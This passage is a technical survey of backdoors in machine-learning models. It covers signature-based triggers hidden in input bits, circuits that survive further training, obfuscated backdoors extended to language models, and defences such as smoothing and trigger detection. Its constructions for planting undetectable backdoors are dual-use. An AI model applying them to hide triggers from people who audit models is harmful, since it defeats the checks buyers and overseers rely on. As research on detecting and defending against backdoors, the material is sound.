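Low rank excludes pseudorandom functions in a similar way. Suppose a model outputs 128 random bits followed by one bit of a keyed function of them, and treat the first 64 bits as the history. If the table had rank at most 100, a tester could choose 200 first halves and 200 second halves at random and query the function on all 40,000 combinations. The 200 by 200 table of answers would also have rank at most 100, but a table of random bits would practically never have a rank that low, so the tester could distinguish the function from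 a random one. A pseudorandom function must therefore have a rank larger than any polynomial, and algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the rank can't learn it efficiently. Noisy parity is hard to learn from samples, but its very small rank makes it easy to learn with queries.

No one has proved that training produces networks in general position or language models of low logit rank. The evidence that it does comes from attacks on fairly small networks and measurements on particular models. It suggests that the bank could recover a small classifier from an honest supplier, especially if the service returned precise scores. It is much less informative about a dishonest supplier, who can choose the weights. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues note that their attack may fail on a network designed to resist it.

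The bank would also have a lot of work left after a successful attack, because it would have only the weights of an equivalent network, perhaps a hundred thousand numbers, with no explanation of what any of them does for a loan application. A copy of a language model's behaviour can be even harder to read than the original. A model of logit rank 4,000, written as the simple machine described above, uses a matrix of 16 million numbers for each token at each position, while TinyStories-8M has only about eight million parameters in total.

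## Backdoors that queries cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier, and that no efficient tester who can only make queries will notice it. In their example, a dishonest supplier chooses the weights of a bank's loan classifier with the bank's tests in mind, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, the supplier changes a few bits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and the classifier approves the loan.

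### What counts as a backdoor

Let Train be the training algorithm that the bank has ordered. It takes samples from a distribution $D$ and returns a classifier $h$ that outputs $-1$ or $1$. A backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms:

- Backdoor also trains on samples from $D$. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key.
- Activate takes an input $x$ and the key. It returns an input $x'$ within distance $\gamma$ of $x$ for which $\tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$.

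The distance can be the number of changed coordinates or the Euclidean distance. In a version for classifiers with real-valued outputs, the key holder also chooses whether the output should be close to $-1$ or $1$.

Undetectability is a separate requirement, and it is always relative to Train. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient algorithm $A$ with query access satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[A^{h}\text{ accepts}]-\Pr[A^{\tilde h}\text{ accepts}]\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(n),$$

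where $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a signature, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a negligible function. The probabilities cover the random choices made in training and in generating the key. It follows that $\tilde h$ must be about as accurate as $h$, because otherwise $A$ could tell them apart by measuring their accuracy. If $h$ is a poor classifier, $\tilde h$ may be just as poor.

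### A checksum as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a trigger that needs no cryptography. The supplier divides the input coordinates into $n$ groups and picks a random $n$-bit string $v$. For each group, a small circuit outputs 1 if the number of non-negative coordinates is odd and 0 if it is even. If these $n$ bits match $v$, the classifier outputs the sign of one coordinate that the supplier chose in advance. Otherwise it returns the original network's answer.

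For any given input, the parities match $v$ with probability $2^{-n}$, but the key holder can make any input match by flipping signs. Suppose there are three groups of three coordinates and $v=101$. If the signs of an input, written as bits, are 110, 010 and 011, the parities are 0, 1 and 0, so all three are wrong. Flipping one sign in each group corrects them. One more flip may be needed to set the output, so the key holder changes the signs of at most $n+1$ coordinates and leaves their magnitudes the same.

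A tester who makes $q$ queries receives the original network's answers until one matches $v$. Up to that point the queries do not depend on $v$, so the chance of a match is at most $q/2^n$, which is negligible for any polynomial number of queries. The checksum is therefore already black-box undetectable, even if the tester has unlimited computing power. It works like the password automaton, except that the key holder can turn any input into one that contains the password.

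However, anyone who reads the network's code can find $v$ and use the backdoor. Anyone who knows the groups can do the same after seeing a single triggered input, because its parities are $v$. Goldwasser and colleagues solve both problems by replacing the checksum with a digital signature.

### A signature as the trigger

The supplier generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. It then treats each input as having three parts $(w,y,\sigma)$, where $y$ is a single bit, $\sigma$ has the length of a signature, and $w$ is everything else. The new classifier is

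$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if }\sigma\text{ is a valid signature of }(w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To activate the backdoor, the key holder sets $y$ to the desired answer, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. With an $n$-bit signature, this changes at most $n+1$ bits. The supplier does not need the training data, because the construction works on any finished classifier.

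The change can be practically invisible. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. A 512-bit signature, the length used in the common Ed25519 scheme, fits into the lowest bits of 512 of these numbers, and $y$ takes one more. At most 513 numbers change, about 0.3% of the total, and each changes by 1. Usually only about half of them need to change, because the other bits are already right.

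*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar attack on image classifiers. A decoder extracts a hidden message and signature from the image, and a separate circuit checks them. If the signature is valid, a switch replaces the classifier's prediction. The attack does not interfere with training, so accuracy on ordinary images stays the same. But the signature covers only a short text and the image's correct label, so someone who copied the hidden message and signature into another image could presumably trigger the backdoor too. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the signature covers the rest of the input, so it does not work if copied to a different one.

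The neural network can include the circuit that checks the signature. If the signature contains a complete record of the verification, as in Angluin and Kharitonov's construction for CNF formulas, a few layers can check every step of the record in parallel. With certain signatures based on lattice problems, adding the check to a network of depth $d$ gives a network of depth $\max(d,4)$, so a network with at least four layers gets no deeper.

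If the supplier builds the circuit from ReLU units, the penalty from the Daniely–Vardi lift can protect it against queries whose values fall between those that encode bits. The penalty keeps the trigger signal at exactly 0 unless the signs of the input encode a valid signature.

### Turning a detector into a forger

Suppose an efficient detector $A$ accepts $h$ and $\tilde h$ with probabilities that differ by $\delta$. A forger who has only the public verification key can use it as follows:

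1. Run Train to obtain an honest classifier $h$. (This requires samples from $D$, which any trainer would also need.)
2. Run $A$. Whenever it queries an input $(w,y,\sigma)$, use the public key to check whether $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $(w,y)$.
3. If it is, stop and output this message and signature as the forgery. Otherwise, answer with $h(w,y,\sigma)$.

When $A$ runs on $h$ and on $\tilde h$ with the same random choices, the two runs are identical until $A$ queries an input that contains a valid signature, because $h$ and $\tilde h$ agree everywhere else. The outcomes can differ only if $A$ makes such a query, so $A$ makes one with probability at least $\delta$. The forger recognises the query and succeeds with at least that probability, without having seen any signatures. If the signature scheme is secure, $\delta$ is negligible.

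This reduction does not weaken the security bound, unlike the proof for the tree construction of pseudorandom functions. If forgers with about the same running time as the detector succeed with probability at most $2^{-100}$, the detector's advantage is also at most $2^{-100}$. The proof only requires a secure signature scheme, which exists if one-way functions do. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the existence of one-way functions the minimal cryptographic assumption.

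The same idea gives a stronger result that covers people who can read the code. Any input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ must contain a valid signature. The full description of $\tilde h$ contains the public key but not the secret key, so a forger who has only the public key could write out that description and give it to someone able to find such an input, who would then return a valid signature. Finding even one such input from the description is therefore as hard as forging a signature.

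A reader of the code can still see the checking circuit and conclude that the classifier has a backdoor. She just cannot produce an input that sets it off. With the password automaton, by contrast, she could read the password off the transition table. (Other constructions hide the backdoor itself from readers of the weights.)

### Why caught examples do not help

An applicant who has bought several altered applications might try to work out how to make more. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if such examples are of no use for this purpose. Their attacker has the code of $\tilde h$ and can have inputs of her choice altered. She wins if she finds two inputs within distance $\gamma$ of each other that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. The second input must not be one of the altered inputs that she received, since otherwise she could pair it with any ordinary input nearby.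 (The first input has to be new as well, or she could hand in a pair she had received in reverse order. The formal definition for classifiers omits this condition.)

An ordinary classifier may have many such pairs without any backdoor, so the definition requires that for every efficient attacker who sees altered inputs, there is another who sees none and succeeds almost as often.

The second attacker generates her own signing and public keys and puts the public key into the code of $\tilde h$. She then runs the first attacker on this modified classifier and uses her signing key to answer its requests for altered inputs. Any new input pair the first attacker finds cannot rely on a valid signature, because that would require a forgery. The pair must therefore exploit a weakness of the original classifier $h$, and it also works on $\tilde h$.

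This argument requires strong unforgeability, meaning that the attacker cannot even produce a different signature for a message she has already seen signed. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box undetectable backdoor is replicable. Its key is a fixed vector that Activate adds to every input, so anyone who sees one input and its altered version can compute the key.

A bank that catches a triggered application can get evidence of a backdoor that it could not have got from queries alone. If it changes any digit, the signature fails and the classifier returns to its normal answer. If a rejected application is approved only when every digit is exactly right, the bank has good reason to suspect a backdoor, but it still cannot generate another triggered application.

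### What a recovered program leaves out

Suppose the bank runs an efficient recovery algorithm on $\tilde h$. Except with negligible probability, none of the algorithm's queries contains a valid signature, so it receives exactly the answers that $h$ would have given. It therefore produces the same program as it would with an honest supplier. Even a perfect algorithm would return a copy of $h$, without the branch that checks signatures.

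Testing will not reveal the omission, even if the bank compares the copy with the supplier's classifier on a billion inputs of its choice. The copy still meets the PAC criterion, as did the automaton that missed the 40-bit password.

More powerful methods also fail to find the backdoor. L* would need a counterexample to correct its conjecture, but every counterexample contains a valid signature, which even a teacher with the full code could not forge efficiently. Attacks that look for creases would treat the checking circuit's units as always off and ignore them, because they stay off until someone with the signing key submits an application.

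The result also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training algorithm produces classifiers that no small change to the input can fool. A supplier could add a signature backdoor to one of them, so that a small change to any input could alter the answer. No efficient test based on queries could distinguish the backdoored classifier from the original, so no such test could certify that the supplier's classifier was robust.

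The theorem shows that suppliers can build such classifiers, but not how many have done so. There is no reason to expect honest training to produce a signature check.

The construction also requires inputs in which an applicant can change several hundred bits without arousing suspicion, for example by writing "133 E 64th St." instead of "133 East 64th Street". If the bank standardises addresses and rounds loan amounts before it runs the classifier, the applicant has far fewer bits to work with. A 20-bit signature would offer no protection, because a tester could try all million or so possibilities on a single application.

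### Further training

A bank that receives the network may train it further on its own data without inspecting the weights. This training does not change the backdoor's checking circuit if the circuit's last unit is a ReLU or threshold unit. The circuit outputs 0 on all of the bank's data, and the output remains 0 when the weights change slightly. The gradient for the circuit's weights is therefore zero, so gradient descent leaves them as they are while the rest of the network trains normally.

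Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect an entire yes-or-no network from gradient descent. They put three copies of the network side by side and add a unit that outputs 1 if

$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge\tfrac32,$$

where $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the copies' outputs. Changing a single weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The last unit is just as stable, since any threshold above 0 and below 3 gives the same result when the three copies agree. The derivative of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero, whatever the input. Gradient descent never changes this network, for any loss that depends only on its outputs.

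The proof considers changes to one weight at a time, which is enough to cover gradients. It does not cover methods that change many weights at once, such as adding random noise to all of them, or weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the output. A bank would also soon notice that a network with three identical copies never learned anything. A supplier would run less risk of being noticed by protecting only the signature circuit.

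### Averaging over noisy copies

Even if the bank cannot detect a backdoor, it may be able to stop the backdoor from working. It could, for example, demand a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, using cryptographic methods for verifying outsourced computations. The supplier could not then add a signature check. But producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training, and the bank must also make sure that the random numbers used in training were really random. The bank would also have to specify the algorithm, which is difficult if it is relying on the supplier's expertise.

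Another option is randomized smoothing. Let $h$ now be the supplier's model, possibly with a backdoor, and suppose it returns a number between $-1$ and $1$. Instead of using $h(x)$, the bank adds Gaussian noise $t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate and averages the outputs over many noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_t[h(x+t)].$$

About 1,060 queries are enough to estimate $g(x)$ to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, however many coordinates the input has. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

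$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This holds for every $h$, however malicious, because two nearby inputs have almost the same noisy copies.

Smoothing reduces accuracy. Let $L$ be the greatest rate at which the correct answer changes with the input, and suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. Smoothing then adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The bank can also measure this reduction in accuracy directly on its own data.

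In the image example, even a little noise disables the signature. A noisy copy that still triggered the backdoor would contain a new valid message-signature pair, which strong unforgeability rules out. But if the supplier uses an error-correcting code, the trigger can survive noise that is small compared with the change that activates it.

The general bound covers every possible trigger of a given size, but it requires far more noise. Changing 513 values by one step each moves the image a distance of at most $\sqrt{513}\approx22.6$. To guarantee that this changes $g$ by no more than 1/4, the bound requires $\sigma\approx348$, which would obliterate the image because pixel values only go up to 255. The bank must also know how large the supplier's changes are, since the bound is useless if the bank's estimate is too low, and the added noise may ruin the classifier if the estimate is too high.

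### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out another weakness of smoothing. A supplier can control the answer at a particular input by corrupting the whole neighbourhood around it, so that the model gives the wrong answer on all the noisy copies. Overall accuracy barely falls, because the neighbourhood is a tiny part of the input space.

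They instead query the classifier only at random inputs that the supplier cannot predict, and use the structure of the correct answers to work out the one the bank wants. The idea comes from older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x+y$, pick a random $u$, use $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it to add the results. Each attempt fails at most 45% of the time, so the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly correct, and nobody has to find out which inputs $P$ gets wrong.

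For classifiers, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success by comparing a procedure's output with an ideal distribution of clean models that does not depend on the supplier's model $\tilde f$. A secure procedure must produce essentially this distribution whenever $\tilde f$ is accurate enough on average, so the supplier's choice of $\tilde f$ has almost no influence on the result.

One of their methods works for yes-or-no functions that are nearly determined by a few parities. It assumes uniformly random bit strings as inputs, and correct answers close to a function $h$ whose parity weights are all either zero or at least $\tau$ in absolute value. The method has three steps:

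1. Use queries to $\tilde f$ and a search like Kushilevitz and Mansour's to list the parities with large weights in $\tilde f$. The list includes every parity with weight at least $2\tau/3$ and none with weight below $\tau/2$.
2. Discard the weights themselves, and estimate new ones for the listed parities from correctly labelled random examples.
3. Output the sign of the resulting weighted sum.

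If $\tilde f$ is accurate enough, each of its weights is within $\tau/3$ of the corresponding weight in $h$. A parity with weight at least $\tau$ in $h$ then has weight at least $2\tau/3$ in $\tilde f$ and is on the list, while a parity with weight zero in $h$ has weight at most $\tau/3$ in $\tilde f$ and is not. The list is therefore the same for every sufficiently accurate $\tilde f$, with or without a backdoor. The new weights come from data that the supplier does not control.

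The supplier's model is still useful because it can answer membership queries. With these queries, a learner can learn decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$ on $n$ bits in polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such trees from random examples alone.

However, the accuracy requirement is strict. The theorem for yes-or-no answers allows $\tilde f$ an error of at most $(\tau/12)^2$. For decision trees of depth 3, $\tau=1/4$, so the supplier's model may be wrong on at most one input in 2,304. For trees of depth 10, the limit is about one in 38 million.

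A second method repairs one answer at a time when the correct answers are close to a linear function of real-valued inputs. To find the answer at $x^*$, it picks two random points on a line through $x^*$ and extends the straight line through their values. Suppose the points are on the same side of $x^*$, at distances 0.7 and 0.9, and the model returns 4.4 and 4.8. The slope is 2, so the answer at $x^*$ should be 3, even if the supplier has planted a different answer there. The method repeats this with other pairs of points and takes the median.

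Each of the two points, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over the whole input region. The supplier's model is then right at both of them with high probability, even if the supplier chose $x^*$. The number of queries does not depend on the number of inputs, and the method needs no labelled examples.

But extending the line magnifies small errors. If both values in the example could be wrong by 0.1, the answer at $x^*$ could be wrong by 0.8. With $n$ input variables, the magnification is proportional to $n$, because in high dimensions both points usually lie near the edge of the region, far from $x^*$ and at nearly equal distances from it. For 100 input variables, the theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is within $\delta/2{,}000$ of the correct answer on most inputs. A similar method for polynomials of degree $k$ uses $k+1$ points on each line, but it can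 magnify errors by a factor on the order of $(nk^2)^k$.

Both methods require the bank to know something about the correct answers and how the inputs are distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some such knowledge is necessary. If the inputs may have any distribution and the labels may be noisy, a result by Feldman implies that queries do not make learning substantially faster, because a learner can draw a large sample, treat it as the entire input distribution, and answer its own queries from the recorded labels. In that setting, cleaning the supplier's model would be no faster than training a new one.

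Loan applications are not uniformly distributed, and nobody has shown that good lending decisions are close to a linear function or a few parities. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence. They leave open whether broader kinds of structure common in real data would also let a bank remove backdoors it cannot detect.

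## What access to the weights adds

A bank that has the weights can look for a backdoor without having to find an input that triggers it. For example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signature check of Goldwasser and colleagues is easy to discover in the weights.

The supplier might respond by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it as a program that behaves the same way and runs at a similar speed, but whose workings are very hard to understand. Ideally for the supplier, the bank would learn nothing from the rewritten code that it could not learn from queries.

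### A secret that any copy of the code gives away

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can scramble every program so that its code reveals no more than queries do. They constructed programs with a secret that anyone can extract from any scrambled version of the code, although queries reveal almost nothing about it.

A simplified version of their construction uses two random 128-bit strings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and has two modes:

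- In password mode, the program takes a string $x$ and returns $\beta$ if $x=\alpha$. Otherwise it returns zeros.
- In test mode, it takes the code of another program $P$ and runs $P$ on $\alpha$ for a limited time. If the result is $\beta$, it returns both secret strings. Otherwise it returns zeros.

Someone who has the code can set it to password mode and feed that version to test mode. Test mode runs it on $\alpha$, gets $\beta$ and returns the secret. Scrambling the code does not prevent this, because the scrambled version must still give the right answers and the person using it doesn't need to understand it.

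An observer with only black-box access would have to submit either $\alpha$ itself or a program that returns $\beta$ on $\alpha$. Any particular query does this with probability at most $2^{-128}$, and every failed query returns zeros, so no feasible number of queries is likely to succeed.

A neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so it cannot take its own, much longer description as an input. Barak and colleagues use encryption to solve this problem for circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist. Their program provides encryptions of the bits of $\alpha$. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a logic gate, it also returns an encryption of the gate's output. Someone who has the circuit for password mode can therefore evaluate it gate by gate on the encrypted bits of $\alpha$ to get an encryption of $\beta$. The program returns the secret when given that encryption. An observer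 limited to queries can request the same gate operations but doesn't have the circuit that shows which ones to request.

Neural networks can compute any circuit, so some networks have this property too. Those networks are artificial, however, and the theorem does not imply that the weights of ordinary networks reveal more than queries do. It also does not rule out obfuscators with weaker guarantees.

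### Tampering only with the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a second backdoor that even an efficient reader of the weights cannot detect. It works for a training method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer of cosine units:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right).$$

The trainer draws each direction $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution, picks each offset $b_i$ at random, and keeps both fixed. Only the weights $w_i$ depend on the data.

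A dishonest supplier runs this method on the data the bank specified and changes only how it draws the directions. The supplier picks a secret vector $k$ and generates directions that look Gaussian, except that $g_i\cdot k$ is always very close to a half-integer such as $-1.5$ or $3.5$. To activate the backdoor, the key holder adds $k$ to the input. Suppose that for one unit $g_i\cdot x+b_i=0.1$, so its cosine is 0.81. If $g_i\cdot k=3.5$, adding $k$ raises the sum to 3.6 and changes the cosine to $-0.81$. The same happens at every unit, so the decision flips whatever weights training produced.

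To detect the backdoor, the bank would have to distinguish these directions from truly Gaussian ones. This is a form of continuous learning with errors (CLWE), a version of the LWE problem with real-valued vectors. The observer sees Gaussian vectors $y$, each with a number

$$z=\gamma\,(y\cdot s)+e \pmod 1,$$

where $s$ is secret and $e$ is a small random error, and must decide whether the numbers $z$ are simply random. Bruna and colleagues showed that this is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, a problem on which much of post-quantum cryptography rests.

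Any efficient detector would give an efficient way to distinguish the two kinds of directions. Given a list of directions of unknown origin, one could train the weights $w_i$ on top of them in the usual way and run the detector on the resulting network. Every step after the random draw is the same in both cases, so any difference the detector finds must come from the directions. As with the 128-bit key, polynomially many directions contain enough information to tell which kind they are, but nobody knows an efficient way to extract it.

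This is why a proof of honest training has to cover the random numbers as well.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a layer of random ReLU units. The layer's weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few input coordinates, and moving an input in that direction raises the network's output. Finding such a direction is the sparse PCA problem. This problem is hard if, as conjectured, no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique, a group of nodes in a random graph that someone has secretly connected to one another. Eggen and colleagues point out that the guarantee is a little weaker here, because a detector's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but need not be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

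Both constructions apply only to networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay random. Training changes every layer of most modern networks, so neither theorem covers them.

### Hiding the check by obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a backdoor construction that can start from a network produced by any training method. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a weaker kind of obfuscation that Barak and colleagues proposed. This guarantees that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build such an obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

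The supplier converts the trained network into a Boolean circuit, adds a backdoor, obfuscates the result and converts it back into a network. The backdoor reads the least significant bits of the input and responds only if they contain a secret seed and a valid signature of the rest of the input. The circuit stores a string $r$ rather than the seed itself, and a seed $s$ passes if $G(s)=r$, where $G$ is a pseudorandom generator that stretches 128 bits to 256.

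To see why nobody can detect this, start from an honest circuit and change it in two steps before obfuscating it:

1. Add the check, but make $r$ a truly random 256-bit string. There are only $2^{128}$ seeds, so the chance that any of them produces $r$ is at most $2^{-128}$. The check is therefore almost certainly dead code, and the circuit computes the same function as before. If the honest circuit has been padded to the same size, obfuscation hides the difference.
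2. Replace $r$ by $G(s^*)$ for a random seed $s^*$. An algorithm that noticed this change could distinguish the generator's output from random bits. But now there is a seed that passes, and the supplier knows it.

Someone who sees a triggered application learns $s^*$, but the backdoor is still non-replicable because they cannot forge the signature needed to trigger it on a new input. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the method to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text.

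In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues warned that indistinguishability obfuscation did not seem strong enough to hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights. The proof works because it changes the baseline, comparing the backdoored network with an honest network that has also gone through the obfuscator. Kalavasis and colleagues justify this baseline by arguing that suppliers have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But every honest model must then contain an obfuscated circuit too, and known obfuscators are far too inefficient for practical use. A bank could also refuse to buy obfuscated networks.

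### Weights that are statistically close to honest ones

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, needs no obfuscation and allows many trained layers. Its backdoored weights are so close in distribution to honest ones that even a detector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The theorem requires networks that meet three constraints:

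- The first layer multiplies the input by a random Gaussian matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, so nearby points stay fairly close and distant points stay fairly far apart.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

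The backdoor is a vector $z$, each of whose entries is $1$ or $-1$, chosen so that $Az$ is extremely close to zero. For any input $x$, the network then gives almost the same output on $x$ and $x+z$, even though every coordinate has changed. In the usual adversarial example, by contrast, a small change to the input produces a large change in the output. The supplier can use the backdoor to change every field of an approved application while the network's output hardly changes, but not to turn a rejection into an approval.

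To plant $z$, the supplier draws each row $u$ of the matrix honestly and then corrects it:

$$a=u+\frac{t-u\cdot z}{n}\,z,$$

where $t$ is a tiny random number. Since $z\cdot z=n$, the new row satisfies $a\cdot z=t$. With 784 inputs, the correction typically moves each weight by about 0.03, compared with a standard deviation of 1.

The correction makes little difference to the distribution of the matrix because honestly generated matrices also have such vectors. For a matrix $A$ with 10 rows and 100 columns and a random $z$, each entry of $Az$ is typically around 10 in size. But of the $2^{100}$ possible choices of $z$, on average about 136 bring all ten entries within 0.02 of zero. The supplier's method favours matrices with more of these vectors. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa prove that, for suitable parameters, the number varies so little between matrices that the bias is small. Any detector's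 advantage is then at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

A simple test that adds up the squares of the weights comes close to this limit. The correction removes nearly all of each row's random variation along $z$, which makes the sum slightly smaller. The paper's demonstration network has a first layer of 256 rows and 784 columns. Without the backdoor, a matrix of this size has an expected sum of squares of 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. The backdoor lowers the expected sum by about 256. If half of all suppliers were dishonest, a bank using this test would guess right about 58% of the time. The test's advantage over random guessing shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

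### Whether the key is worth having

Undetectability does not guarantee that the key gives its holder any special power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa therefore define a backdoor's strength as the smallest distance an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs of two different inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs of $x$ and $x+z$. A backdoor is useful only if its strength is greater than one.

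Ignoring smaller factors, they prove a strength of at least

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs and a first layer of 100 rows, this is about $10^{27}/\beta$. An outsider who found two inputs with outputs nearly as close as the supplier's would also have found inputs that nearly coincide after the first layer, because the later layers do not shrink distances much. The difference between those inputs would solve a problem that is intractable if lattice problems are hard in the worst case.

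This argument usually does not apply to classifiers like the bank's, which reduce many numbers to a single decision. Layers that compress their input can map distant points to the same output, which violates the second constraint. The supplier's method would still work on such a classifier, but an outsider might be able to find equally good pairs.

Experiments on single random layers with 100 inputs suggest that the planted vector gives a greater advantage than the theorem guarantees. It did about a billion times better than the best vectors that three other algorithms found. But the supplier had made $Az$ so small that the proof of statistical closeness no longer applied, and it is only a conjecture that efficient detectors would still fail.

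By the same standard, the random-feature backdoor of 2022 has a strength below one, an observation that Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. This is easy to check when the network has fewer cosine units than inputs, because an outsider can solve the linear equations $g_i\cdot v=1/2$ for all the units at once, and adding $v$ to any input then flips the decision. With 500 units and 1,000 inputs, the shortest solution is about 0.5 long, whereas the length of the secret key grows with the number of inputs. The key does have the advantage of changing only a few inputs, while $v$ changes them all. The 2022 construction still proves that weights can hide a planted vector, but a bank should worry at least as much about outsiders who can attack the same network without a key.

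### Two attacks on trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 adapt the sparse PCA construction to modern image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and Vision Transformers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a sparse signal to a trained network's last layers and mask it with random noise. They claim to prove that, if sparse PCA is hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this backdoored network from the original with only noise added. The proof does not compare the backdoored network with the original weights, and Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce the noisy version. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the noisy network gives the same classifications as the original, so a sound detector would have to pass it as clean. That is reasonable for a detector that must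 never accuse an innocent supplier. However, the theorem would not apply to a bank that rejected all networks with unexplained noise, just as it could reject obfuscated ones.

In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across three datasets, three existing detectors did little better than chance. The attack also lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, and a bank with good test data might notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

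Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by amplifying a direction that the trained network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the change is undetectable. They report high attack success rates and a negligible loss of accuracy, and none of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

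Even if the bank cannot tell whether a network has a backdoor, it may be able to tell whether a particular application is setting one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution $D$ and an original function $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$.
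2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at $x^*$, but on no more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs under $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, each with probability 1/2, and must decide which. The defender has the function's full description and can draw labelled examples of it.

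The class is defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins at least that often against every attacker.

The attacker must commit to $f$ before seeing the trigger, because otherwise the game could be hopeless for the defender. For example, suppose each function accepts a single string and rejects everything else. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could let $f$ accept $x^*$ and let $f^*$ accept some other random string. The defender would then almost always see a function that accepts one string and an input that it rejects, whether it was given $f$ or $f^*$.

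When the class is learnable, the defender can test a suspicious input by drawing a batch of examples of the function it has received, learning a copy from them, and comparing the two functions' answers on that input. If the input is a trigger, the copy will usually lack the backdoor and give the original answer, so the two answers will differ. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, a batch of 200,000 examples has less than a 20% chance of containing even one input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. The defender repeats the test with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.

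Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently PAC-learnable class is efficiently defendable in this way, provided $\varepsilon$ is smaller than some inverse polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. If computing time is unlimited, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

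This method needs only examples and the answer on the suspicious input, so a bank could use it without the weights. However, the guarantee covers triggers drawn at random from $D$, not inputs a supplier has constructed, such as applications with a signature in their last digits.

Christiano and colleagues prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, polynomial-size circuits are not efficiently defendable, even when the defender has the full code. Their attacker uses a pseudorandom function whose key can be punctured at $x^*$. The punctured key gives the function's value everywhere else, but the value at $x^*$ still looks random. In the tree construction, for example, one can puncture a key at 010 by replacing the root with the strings at nodes 1, 00 and 011, which are enough to compute the other seven leaves.

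The original function $f$ is an obfuscated circuit for the pseudorandom function, with one output bit. The backdoored $f^*$ is an obfuscated circuit that contains the punctured key and a separately stored wrong answer for $x^*$. A third obfuscated circuit contains the punctured key and the right answer. This circuit computes the same function as $f$, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from $f^*$ only in the stored bit, and someone with the punctured key cannot tell the right bit from the wrong one. An efficient defender given the complete circuit and the actual trigger therefore does hardly better than random guessing at telling $f$ from $f^*$.

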